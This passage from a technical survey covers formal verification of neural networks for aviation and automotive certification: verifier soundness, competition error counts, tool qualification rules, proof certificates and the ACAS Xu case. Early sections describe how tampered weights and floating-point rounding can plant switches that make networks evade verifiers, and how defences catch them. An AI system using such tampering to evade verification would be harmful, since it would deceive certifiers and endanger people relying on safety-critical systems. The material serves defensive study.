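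Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence against this particular attack. They changed every weight at random by up to one part in a billion, which left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11 percent. The two huge weights then no longer cancel, and the remainder is far larger than 1. In about half of cases this permanently disables the switch. In the other half the switch still works, but in a test on one such network, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3 percent of the images. A certifier could therefore approve the altered network instead of the original, though other numerical attacks may still work against it.

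### Rounding inside the network

Exact arithmetic in the verifier would have stopped that attack, but the deployed program would still make rounding errors. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) again used MIPVerify, but they kept the weights unchanged and searched for images on which these errors make the program's output contradict the proof.

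They took 32 test images that MIPVerify had proved robust from each of two datasets. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just prove robustness, then took the image in the box that came closest to a wrong label. They changed its pixels at random by up to 0.0000002 at a time, keeping it in the box, to try to make rounding errors change the label. They repeated this for each of five ways of computing the network's convolutional layers. The table shows how many of the 32 attempts succeeded in each case.

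| Implementation | Handwritten digits (ε = 0.1) | CIFAR-10 (ε = 2/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

In total, 82 of 320 attempts succeeded, including half of those on the Winograd method. This method rearranges the calculation to use fewer multiplications but produces larger rounding errors. The figures don't measure how often proofs fail in practice, because Jia and Rinard moved every image to the edge of what the verifier could prove.

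CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones, so its loose bounds prevented false proofs for the darkened images. But when Jia and Rinard also designed the network, CROWN produced false proofs of robustness for all five implementations.

A verifier can keep its bounds correct for the mathematical network by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but the running program's output can still fall outside them. For the sum from the start of this section, a verifier that adds in the order (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 has nothing to round and gets the interval [1, 1], which is correct for the exact sum. A program that computes (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ returns 0, which is outside that interval.

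*No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, turns this gap into a more general attack than the hidden switch. Their networks contain neurons whose output depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic. Such a network can behave correctly on the certifier's machine and mislabel inputs on the vehicle's computer. The attack misled every verifier they tested, including ones whose bounds are correct for exact arithmetic. A certifier who reruns the network on a laptop, or even reruns the proof, therefore can't rule out a different result on board.

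### Networks that nobody built to deceive

Murray's experiments are the best evidence on ordinary networks. They use a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that calculates in exact fractions, so the certifier itself introduces no rounding error. It relies on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between two labels' scores can change as the input changes. If the correct label's score exceeds every other score by more than L × ε, no input change of size ε or less can change the predicted label. With L = 2 and ε = 0.3, the lead must be more than 0.6.

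Here ε limits the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If all 784 pixels of an image change equally, ε = 0.3 lets each change by about 0.01.

Counterexamples exist for all three networks that Murray tested, but in 32-bit arithmetic the search found them only for artificial inputs and at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. Murray then looked for counterexamples that would matter to a user, meaning a certified test image and another ordinary 8-bit image within the usual radius of it that the network labels differently. The search found none for the networks as trained.

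Murray then tampered with the weights. In the digit network, this meant adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. In 32-bit arithmetic, 0.3 plus a million rounds to 1,000,000.3125, so subtracting the million leaves 0.3125. More error builds up as the output layer adds these large numbers.

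| Network | ε | False proofs found, as trained | False proofs found, after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 0 | 24 (0.25%) |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.25 | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

The tampered digit network still labels 98.33 percent of test images correctly, against 98.40 percent before tampering. All these counts are lower limits because the search can miss counterexamples. The certifier could not tell the tampered networks from the untampered ones because their exact versions are almost the same.

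A rough calculation suggests why rounding rarely undermines proofs about ordinary networks. Suppose that the correct label's smallest lead within each box is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across images, and that rounding can shift it by a millionth. Only about one proof in a million would then be at risk. That risk is negligible for a thousand test images, but about three proofs would be doubtful among the 3.2 million boxes that cover the input space of a network with five inputs.

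The estimate does not apply when a developer asks for the *largest* ε at which a network is robust, an open question that ISO/IEC 24029-2 allows. At that ε, the smallest lead is close to zero by definition. Jia and Rinard created the same situation by darkening images, so the developer should claim a somewhat smaller radius.

Rounding can also break some properties more easily than it breaks robustness. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that SoftSign, the activation function x / (1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. At x = 3 + 2⁻²², the computer rounds the denominator to 4 and returns slightly more than 0.75. At the larger input 3 + 2⁻²¹, the denominator is exact and the result rounds to 0.75. A proof that a warning score never falls as an intruder gets closer could fail in this way by accident.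 The drop is only 0.00000006, so it would matter only if another part of the system depended on the exact order of the scores.

### Borderline counterexamples in the competition

The organisers of VNN-COMP have had to decide what counts as a counterexample when computers give different outputs for the same network and input. In 2025, tools were supposed to report both the input and the output of each counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues write that some reported outputs differed from those that ONNX Runtime, the program used for checking, computed from the same inputs. The organisers discarded all the reported outputs and judged each input by the output that ONNX Runtime computed.

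Earlier editions also allowed a small tolerance on the constraints, including those on the input, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, if a property covers pixel changes up to 0.02, one tool could correctly prove the property as written while another reports a violation at 0.02001.

Under the 2026 rules, as Ladner and colleagues describe them, the input in a claimed counterexample has to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise a tool that reported a proof. For example, if a property requires an output of at least 0.9, a claimed counterexample with an output of 0.90005 is within this tolerance. Two contradictory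 answers can therefore both earn points, but only in borderline cases.

Ladner and colleagues concede that keeping the software fixed makes results reproducible but cannot define validity independently of the implementation. Each team also chooses the type of machine the check runs on, so two teams could in principle get different verdicts on the same input.

This tolerance is a sensible compromise for a contest between tools, but a certifier shouldn't adopt it, because a certifier needs to know whether the product violates the property on its own hardware. If a reported counterexample does not violate the property on the target hardware, the applicant still has to explain why a nearby input or another order of additions would not cause a violation.

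### Remedies and their costs

Outward rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, protects the verifier's own calculation from rounding errors. It slows the verifier somewhat and makes the bounds slightly looser at each step. In PyRAT's 2025 entry, its developers claim "floating-point soundness" for the tool, which ran on a machine without a graphics processor. The entry on α,β-CROWN lists 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and includes no such claim.

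A proof covers the running program only if its bounds also allow for the network's rounding errors, which depend on how the program does its arithmetic. A proof for ordinary sums of products may not hold if the deployed library switches to the Winograd method or to a lower precision. Jia and Rinard suggest that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

A developer could leave a safety margin for rounding errors by proving robustness at ε = 0.1 and claiming it only at ε = 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that such a margin does not guarantee robustness, because rounding errors in some networks can be much larger than the margin, and an attacker can make them so. A margin is reliable only if someone has calculated how large the errors can get.

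Murray's method does that. It proves robustness only if

lead − L × ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

where E₁ limits the effect of rounding at the test image itself and E₂ limits it everywhere within ε. Both are needed because the Lipschitz constant applies only to the exact network. The argument starts from the rounded scores at the test image, moves to the exact ones, crosses the box, and then returns to rounded scores. In the example with a lead of 0.7 and L × ε = 0.6, the proof survives as long as E₁ and E₂ add up to less than 0.1. Tampering with the weights makes them large, and the method rejects every proof that Murray's search had refuted.

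The method takes milliseconds per image. It only slightly reduces the share of images that are both correctly labelled and proved robust, except on CIFAR-10, where the loss is larger. Most of that loss disappears if the developer also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measures how far the two versions differ. ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, lost most of its proofs on most of the same networks in 32-bit arithmetic.

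Murray's certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks so far, and in 16-bit arithmetic the error terms grow too large for it to be useful. A tool for the large image classifiers in VNN-COMP would need similar bounds for other kinds of layers.

Quantisation replaces a network's numbers with whole numbers, often of 8 bits, to save memory and time. If weights between −1 and 1 are rounded to 256 evenly spaced levels, the levels are about 0.0078 apart and each weight can shift by up to 0.0039. For a neuron that takes 784 pixels with brightness up to 1 as input, the sum can change by as much as 3.1. A proof about the original network therefore gives very little assurance about the quantised one, and the developer needs to verify the quantised network itself.

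Adding whole numbers gives the exact sum in any order, provided the totals fit in the integer type. Jia and Rinard describe how to get the same exactness on floating-point hardware. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, the exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. Rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ then restores the exact sum, as long as the computer's error is less than half of s₀s₁.

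Cima and colleagues note that many quantised networks don't get the full benefit because they convert back to floating point for some activation functions. Some also recompute the scale for each input, which gives the verifier one more operation to model. Coarse numbers can also make a network less accurate. Binarised networks, such as the fragile traffic sign classifiers at VNN-COMP, are the most extreme form of quantisation.

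Developers can also apply a software verifier to the source code that runs the network. The code specifies the order of operations and the number format, so a proof can cover rounding directly, as well as ordinary programming mistakes in the code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports that earlier attempts had mixed results. The tools have to reason about every rounded operation, and a network performs far more of them than most control software of similar length. For the proof to apply to the compiled program, the compiler also has to preserve the order of operations in the source code, which some optimization settings allow it to change.

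### Keeping a guarantee through implementation

Aviation guidance treats rounding as one part of a larger problem. In EASA's process, developers train a network on one set of hardware and software and run it on another. Before running it, they may convert the file format, quantise the weights and prune the network by removing parts that contribute little. Cima and colleagues note that even converting the format can change the network's behaviour, for example if the same setting means different things in two libraries.

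They list conditions of decreasing strength that the final network could meet, and each has different consequences for a proof:

- *Its outputs equal the original's for every input.* Every proof carries over. Cima and colleagues consider this condition probably unreachable.
- *Its outputs stay within a known distance η of the original's for every input.* A robustness proof carries over if the correct label leads by more than 2η throughout the box, because one score can fall by η while another rises by η.
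- *Its outputs are equal or close on average.* This can preserve an estimate of the error rate. It does not preserve a proof, because the exceptions may include a counterexample.

Cima and colleagues suggest measuring error rates again on the final hardware, which is possible because a test set is finite. A proof covers every image in a box, which is too many to run, so a developer who wants to keep the proof has to verify the converted network and bound any remaining rounding error. The report also recommends quantising and pruning during training, so that the network the developer verifies afterwards is closer to the one used in flight.

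Fixing the order of operations would make that last step easier. On a graphics processor, a developer could choose the programs for each layer in advance instead of letting the library pick them at run time. Cima and colleagues see nothing to prevent this, but doing so would tie the product to one hardware configuration and a few data layouts. Manufacturers also keep much of the processors' internal scheduling secret and replace their designs every few years, while aircraft stay in service for decades.

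Daedalean prefers field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the developer configures. They give the developer more control over how the calculation runs, and so a better chance of matching it to what the verifier analysed. But the developer also has to design and verify the circuits.

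## Can a verifier be trusted as certification evidence?

A verifier's output alone is not enough to serve as certification evidence. Researchers have caught leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026, reporting false properties as proved. There is also no well-known case of anyone qualifying a neural network verifier for an aircraft or car project. Proof certificates may avoid both problems, because the certifier then has to trust only a small checking program. So far, most work on them concerns one verifier and small networks.

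### Catching false proofs

Testing whether a verifier reports false proofs requires properties that are false but hard to refute. Many verifiers begin with a quick search for counterexamples, and if they find one, they never run the code that produces proofs.

*SoundnessBench* supplies such properties. Zhou, Shen and colleagues chose random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers and picked a point near the edge of the box around each one. They trained small networks to mislabel that point but label the rest of the box correctly. Correcting a network at one point tends to break it at another, so they kept correcting errors from the last 300 rounds of attacks, not only the latest. They also gave the wrong label a lead of only about 0.01, because a larger lead made the planted point easier to find.

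The team discarded every planted counterexample that strong attacks could find, leaving 206 across 26 networks. Each network also has ten inputs without a planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

Three of the four verifiers in the study reported false proofs when given 100 seconds per property. The table covers only the networks on which this happened.

| Verifier | Kind of network | False proofs |
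|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Average pooling | 10 of 10 when splitting on neurons, 7 of 10 when splitting on inputs |
| NeuralSAT | Average pooling | 10 of 10 when splitting on neurons, 4 of 10 when splitting on inputs |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Tanh activation | 10 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Vision transformer | 19 of 20 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported none, but neither could handle the transformers.

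The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. An average pooling layer slides a window across an image and replaces the numbers inside it with their average. Both tools compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which computed them as if the window always moved by exactly its own width. The window moved differently in these networks, so the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their tool works with the Gurobi solver, but nobody has found the exact cause.

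A certifier who checks a result with a second verifier may still accept a false proof. Here, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have produced the same false proofs. Verifiers often share components. SuperSimple also uses auto_LiRPA, and six of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition use Gurobi or can do so. A second verifier's result is much stronger evidence if the two tools share neither auto_LiRPA nor Gurobi.

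Marabou had already had a problem with transformers in the 2023 competition. It reported proofs for every query in the vision transformer benchmark, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of an external solver. This is another reason to be cautious about ACT's 200 proofs on that benchmark.

Passing SoundnessBench is fairly weak evidence that a verifier is sound. Zhou and colleagues broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by making them discard a random share of the new cases at each step of branch and bound. On the four networks tested, neither tool produced a false proof until it discarded at least 38 percent of them. A verifier that discarded a third of its new cases at each step would have passed, probably because the remaining cases were still too hard to finish in time.

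The SAT ReLU benchmark instead derives its correct answers from logic formulas. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of which have a solution, and turned each into a network much as Katz and colleagues did in their NP-completeness proof. A second output rejects inputs other than 0 and 1. Each network has a counterexample exactly when its formula has a solution, so the correct answer is known in advance.

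In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 queries correctly, according to Ladner and colleagues. PyRAT answered 89 and made no errors, while CORA got one wrong and SuperSimple got 14 wrong. But all the networks in this benchmark have a single hidden layer of ReLUs, so it could not have exposed the pooling bug.

### What the competition's error counts include

Ladner and colleagues also count "incorrect results (or missing CE)" for the whole regular track, where CE stands for counterexample:

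| Tool | Count | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on a version of SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP |
| SuperSimple | 14 | All on SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on the sheared digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Both on the generated pictures of vehicles |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
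| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none.

These figures don't separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples. A false proof can let a dangerous network into service, while an invalid counterexample mostly wastes time because it is easy to expose.

Agate's errors seem to be mostly invalid counterexamples. Its developer, David Shriver, attributes them to a last-minute bug in the step that writes counterexamples out. This fits the safeNLP results, where 662 properties were false and Agate had 661 errors. But on three other benchmarks, at least 14 of Agate's errors concern properties that α,β-CROWN proved. If those proofs are right, Agate reported violations that don't exist, which a bug in writing out counterexamples can't fully explain.

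The count also leaves out false proofs that no other tool refuted, so a tool with an unsound method can still be credited with proofs. SobolBox samples the network, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports a proof if none of them breaks the property. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition credited it with 204 proofs in 2026 and 1,122 in 2025. The organisers say they will explore using known answers where a benchmark has them, which would help on SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench but not on networks from real applications.

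Even the errors that the organisers do catch depend on the rules. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues scored the same answers twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 0.000001:

| Tool | Errors, no tolerance | Errors, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

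The total number of errors rose from 62 to 495. When the organisers accepted a counterexample from one tool, they had to count any other tool's proof of that property as wrong. Each tool's number of proofs fell by exactly as much as its errors rose. Many of these errors may come from rounding rather than faulty reasoning.

A certifier therefore can't calculate a failure rate from these counts. One known error in 3,165 answers is a good record for α,β-CROWN, but the queries aren't a random sample, and the number of undetected errors is unknown.

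### Qualifying a verifier for aviation

Under DO-178C, an applicant has to qualify a tool if its output replaces or reduces a required step and nobody checks that output. The companion standard DO-330 sets out what qualification involves. There are five tool qualification levels (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. The level depends on the software's assurance level and on what harm an error in the tool could do:

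| Possible effect of a tool error | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool puts an error into the software, as a code generator could | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| The tool misses an error, and the applicant has used its results to cut back other checks or development steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| The tool only misses an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A verifier doesn't change the network, so the top row doesn't apply. If an applicant at level A uses a proof to drop tests, the middle row gives TQL-4. The applicant could argue for TQL-5 on the grounds that the verifier automates only one check, but that argument is hard to defend if the proof also replaces tests that served other purposes.

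At TQL-4, the main things to produce are:

- a qualification plan that identifies the version of the tool and the steps its results will replace
- operational requirements, which describe from the user's side what the tool accepts, what it reports and where its limits lie
- plans for the tool's development and verification, and requirements that cover its functions in detail
- tests against both sets of requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs and tests in the environment where the applicant will use the tool
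- records of versions, known problems and quality checks, with a final summary for the authority

TQL-5 requires much less. The applicant still writes operational requirements and tests the tool against them, but doesn't need records from its developers. Because EASA is initially capping networks at level C, a verifier needs only TQL-5 either way. Qualification is therefore less of an obstacle than its reputation suggests for the networks that regulators are likely to approve soon, though ED-324/ARP6983 could still add rules.

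DO-330 covers the program, while DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, covers the reasoning behind it. DO-333 calls for notation with a precise mathematical meaning, a justification that each method is sound, and a description and justification of every assumption in the analysis. It uses "sound" as verification researchers do.

The pooling bug shows why an applicant needs both documents. The published method for computing linear bounds is sound, so a paper proving this could provide much of the justification needed under DO-333. The error was in the library that implemented the method, and tests under DO-330 should reveal such errors. The bug also involved an assumption that the tool's users didn't know about, that the window width equals the step. If this had been documented, an applicant could have checked it against the network in a minute.

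DO-333's requirement for precise notation would have been hard to meet with VNN-LIB 1.0, but should be easier to meet with version 2.0. DO-333 still calls for tests on the target computer, so an applicant couldn't drop testing altogether even with a perfect verifier.

### Tool confidence in cars

Under ISO 26262, whether a tool needs qualification depends on how a malfunction could affect the product and whether it would be caught. Engineers first decide whether a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product or leave one undetected. If so, they rate the chance that the rest of the process would prevent or detect the malfunction. A high chance gives tool confidence level TCL1, which requires no qualification. A medium chance gives TCL2, and anything lower gives TCL3.

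A verifier can leave an error undetected. If the manufacturer also runs extensive tests, they would expose a grossly faulty verifier, which might justify TCL2. But they would rarely expose a false proof that misses a single hard-to-find counterexample, so TCL3 is the safer assumption.

At TCL3 and ASIL D, ISO 26262 highly recommends qualifying a tool by validating it or by developing it under a safety standard. It recommends, less strongly, evaluating the tool's development process or using increased confidence from use. Confidence from use requires a systematic record of malfunctions from earlier use for a similar purpose, and competition results aren't a good substitute for that record.

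### Research tools against these rules

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) says that the field has so far prioritized mainly efficient algorithms and tools. That focus is reasonable for research, but it leaves several problems for anyone who wants to qualify a verifier.

Qualification applies to a particular version in a particular environment. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition entry separately and asks people to use it only to reproduce the results, and to use the main version for everything else. An applicant would therefore normally install a different version from the one that scored well. The 2025 and 2026 competition reports give the same version identifier for NeuralSAT, though its errors rose from 5 to 94. An auditor would have to find out whether the code stayed the same or one of the reports names the wrong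 version.

Several teams choose different settings for different benchmarks. NNV's developers tailor their approach to each benchmark, and PyRAT's choose among several modes, although NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. An applicant would have to fix the settings before the tests or test every setting that the engineers may use.

α,β-CROWN also runs in a large software environment, which includes PyTorch, NVIDIA's software for graphics processors and, for some problems, Gurobi. Qualification tests run all of this together, but an update to any part can mean repeating them. Some results also vary between runs. When Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with five different random seeds, the share of planted counterexamples it found in one network ranged from 56 to 67 percent. This variation doesn't make its proofs unsound, but it complicates a test that is supposed to give the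 same result every time.

None of these problems rules out using a verifier as certification evidence. A company could freeze one version, restrict it to a few layer types, run it without a graphics processor and test it thoroughly, though it would then fall behind on speed. It could also add a simple safeguard that ACT already has, which runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values inside it stay within the computed bounds. This can reveal large errors in the bounds, but it probably doesn't catch everything, since ACT still gave ten wrong answers.

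None of the 13 tool descriptions in the 2026 report mentions qualification. This is only weak evidence that none of the tools has been qualified, because the descriptions are mainly about methods and a company could qualify a tool privately for its own project.

### A verifier written by an AI model

Vibecheck took second place in both tracks in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software made by describing what you want and letting an AI model write the code. It combines most of the methods covered earlier, including zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they think may be new.

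Vibecheck had no incorrect results in either track, a better record than several tools that specialists have developed for years. This makes it hard to argue that AI-written code is automatically less reliable. As with the other tools, however, nobody has checked the proofs that no competitor refuted.

At TQL-5, the origin of the code hardly matters, because the applicant doesn't need the developer's records. TQL-4 is harder to meet because it assumes that somebody planned the tool, wrote down its requirements and tested the code against them. An AI model can write these documents, even after the fact, and they may look better than what a university group would produce. But they are valuable mainly because writing requirements separately from the code gives people a chance to notice a misunderstanding. If one model writes the requirements, the code and the tests, all three may contain the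 same error, such as treating pooling windows as if they never overlap, and checking them against each other wouldn't reveal it.

A model trained on public code may also repeat mistakes in that code. So a certifier who wants to use Vibecheck as a second opinion on α,β-CROWN can't establish that the two tools are independent just by comparing the libraries they use.

Short development times also undermine confidence from use, because if a team can replace a verifier in two months, few versions will be in service long enough to build up a record. Qualifying each new version from scratch would be slow and expensive, so it makes sense to look for evidence that doesn't depend on how the verifier was written.

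### How a proof certificate works

The two-neuron network from the section on how verifiers work is small enough that we can show a complete proof certificate for it. Its output is y = h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ both equal ReLU(x), and the property to prove is |y| ≤ 0.25. The certificate has to rule out two kinds of counterexample, y > 0.25 and y < −0.25. The argument for the second is the same as for the first, with the signs reversed.

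The verifier splits the problem at x = 0. For x ≥ 0, the network consists of three equations:

h₁ − x = 0

h₂ − x = 0

y − h₁ + h₂ = 0

For this case, the certificate contains just three multipliers: 1, −1 and 1. The checker multiplies each equation by its number and adds them up:

(h₁ − x) − (h₂ − x) + (y − h₁ + h₂) = y

The right-hand sides add up to 0, so y = 0, which contradicts y > 0.25. For x ≤ 0, the first two equations become h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0, and the same multipliers give y = 0.

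Finding the multipliers can take a lot of work, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) explains that a version of Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints of a case contradict each other.

A larger proof is a tree that forks at each case split and has a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how a checker works through it. The checker first confirms that the constraints at the root match the network and the property. It then visits each branch, confirms that any intermediate results follow from a short list of permitted rules, and checks the multipliers at the end. SoundnessBench could miss a verifier that lost a third of its cases, but the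 checker would reject that verifier's certificate because branches would be missing.

### Results and limits so far

Isac and colleagues built certificates into Marabou and tried them on the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou produced them in almost all cases, with little added running time. When a certificate fails its check, the user gets a warning. The proof may be false, or rounding may have spoiled the record of a correct one. In that case, a slower and more precise solver can sometimes redo the faulty branch. If it can't, a certifier should treat the result as inconclusive.

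Certificate size is a bigger problem. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) point out that a certificate grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. For the ACAS Xu property that took Reluplex 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, the multipliers alone would take up roughly 3.6 GB if each final case needed one 8-byte multiplier for each of the 300 ReLUs. That is manageable, but VGG-16 has about 13.6 million ReLUs, so a single case could take more than 100 MB, and a proof with thousands of cases would take hundreds of gigabytes.

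Researchers are working on smaller certificates. A verifier derives many intermediate results, or lemmas, before it reaches a contradiction, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes those that the contradiction doesn't need. Elboher and colleagues consider verifiers that replace a large network with a smaller one whose outputs cover the original's. One part of their certificate proves the property for the small network, and the other proves that the small network covers the large one. Existing tools could already produce the first part, and Elboher and colleagues' preliminary work proposes a way to produce the second.

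Most of this research builds on Marabou, which didn't enter the 2026 competition. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), by Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer, who also work on NeuralSAT, proposes a format that different verifiers can produce. It mainly records which neurons are on or off in each case, which keeps the certificate compact but means the checker has to do more of the reasoning. Ladner and colleagues call requiring certificates at VNN-COMP a "longer term goal", as the organisers did the year before.

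### What a checked proof still assumes

The checker is also a program and may have bugs. Isac and colleagues treat theirs as trusted code, which is more reasonable for a small program than for a whole verifier. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote the checker for Marabou's certificates in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that it accepts only valid certificates. Their version uses exact arithmetic, which is slower but prevents rounding errors from making it accept a false proof.

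Certificates could make qualification much easier. Because the checker examines the verifier's output, an applicant has a good argument that only the checker needs qualifying under DO-330. Under ISO 26262, a reliable checker is very likely to catch a false proof, which supports TCL1 for the verifier. The team could then update the verifier weekly, run it on any graphics processor or have an AI model rewrite it, all without requalifying it.

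A valid certificate still doesn't show that the property is worth proving, or that the deployed program, which rounds its calculations, behaves like the network in the proof. It also doesn't cover faults in the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* finds this gap in existing verification techniques generally.

Before checking a proof, the checker has to translate the network and property files into the constraints at the root of the tree. If it used a library that misread pooling layers, it could accept a valid proof about the wrong network. An applicant should therefore write the translation code independently of the verifier, and test it by running the original network on many inputs and confirming that the results satisfy the constraints.

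## Where has formal verification produced usable evidence?

The strongest published cases come from aviation and concern networks whose inputs are physical quantities rather than images. One network estimates how long a bearing will last. Others replace the lookup table of a collision-avoidance system. The most convincing design keeps part of that table as a fallback, so a failed proof requires some extra memory but does not reduce safety. No regulator is publicly known to have approved a neural network whose application included a formal proof.

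### The remaining life of a bearing

ForMuLA, the joint project of EASA and Collins Aerospace, published its report in April 2023. Its practical example is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. According to EASA, the estimates are for maintenance on the ground, so an error could lead to a bad maintenance decision but not to a bad command in flight.

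The three Collins networks from the section on size perform this task, and Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, proposed them as a test problem for verifiers. The properties are of three kinds:

- *Stability.* A small disturbance of the inputs moves the estimate by no more than a set amount. ISO/IEC would call this a sensitivity property.
- *Monotonicity.* If a sign of wear grows over the period the network looks at, the estimated life must not go up.
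- *Range.* If the inputs lie within stated limits, so does the estimate.

An engineer can justify these properties without knowing the true remaining life of any bearing, which makes them practical to write down. For the same reason, proving them doesn't show that the network's estimates are accurate. A network that always outputs "500 hours" would satisfy the first two. Checking accuracy still requires tests on real bearings.

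In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2024), Kirov, Rollini and colleagues used abstract interpretation to look for proofs and simulation to look for counterexamples. Today's best tools answer every competition query about these networks, though some answers may be counterexamples rather than proofs.

The main gap is between the requirement and what the tools check. The requirement is global, since the estimator should behave sensibly for every bearing in service. Kirov and colleagues replaced it with local properties around the points in the test dataset, and left the question of how good a substitute these are to future work. With 400 or more inputs, small boxes around those points can't cover the input space, so it is still an assumption that the proofs show the requirement is met.

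EASA concluded that formal methods can serve its objectives on stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need to scale better and apply more widely, especially for models with many inputs. The ForMuLA project recommended no particular tool. Cofer (2023), one of the Collins researchers, described one of the project's aims in the talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* as proposing formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance. However, ForMuLA was a research contract, and nobody used its proofs to get the estimator approved.

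### Replacing a 2 GB table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It regularly looks up the current encounter in a set of tables and picks one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original tables took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers removed entries to shrink them by a factor of about 180, but they still need over 2 GB, more than the 512 MB that *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* gives as the memory of a recent flight management computer.

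Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the tables, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) puts their total size at about 3 MB. At four bytes per parameter, 45 networks with about 13,000 parameters each need about 2.3 MB, far less than the 150 MB that some papers report.

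Developers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that this was not enough, because its neural networks accept a continuous range of inputs and might give wrong advice for values between those simulated. In 2017 they produced the first proofs about these networks, some of which took days to compute. Today's best verifiers need at most about two minutes per proof. MathWorks' tutorial *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows MATLAB users how to prove that a network advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

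About a quarter of α,β-CROWN's answers on these networks in the 2026 competition were counterexamples, each of which the manufacturer would have to fix or explain in a real project. The proofs are also limited as evidence, because the researchers chose the properties themselves. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) object that the ten properties from 2017 have no explicit link to the official standard for ACAS Xu, and don't consider them enough for certification.

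Most of the properties also concern a single advisory, while the system is meant to keep two aircraft apart over a whole encounter. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion and found the system unsafe. Other researchers proved that the aircraft stays safe in ten chosen encounters at equal altitude, even with some uncertainty about the starting positions. The results are compatible because the proof doesn't rule out collisions in other encounters. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) also obtained guarantees for whole encounters, but for simplified open-source systems modelled on ACAS X.

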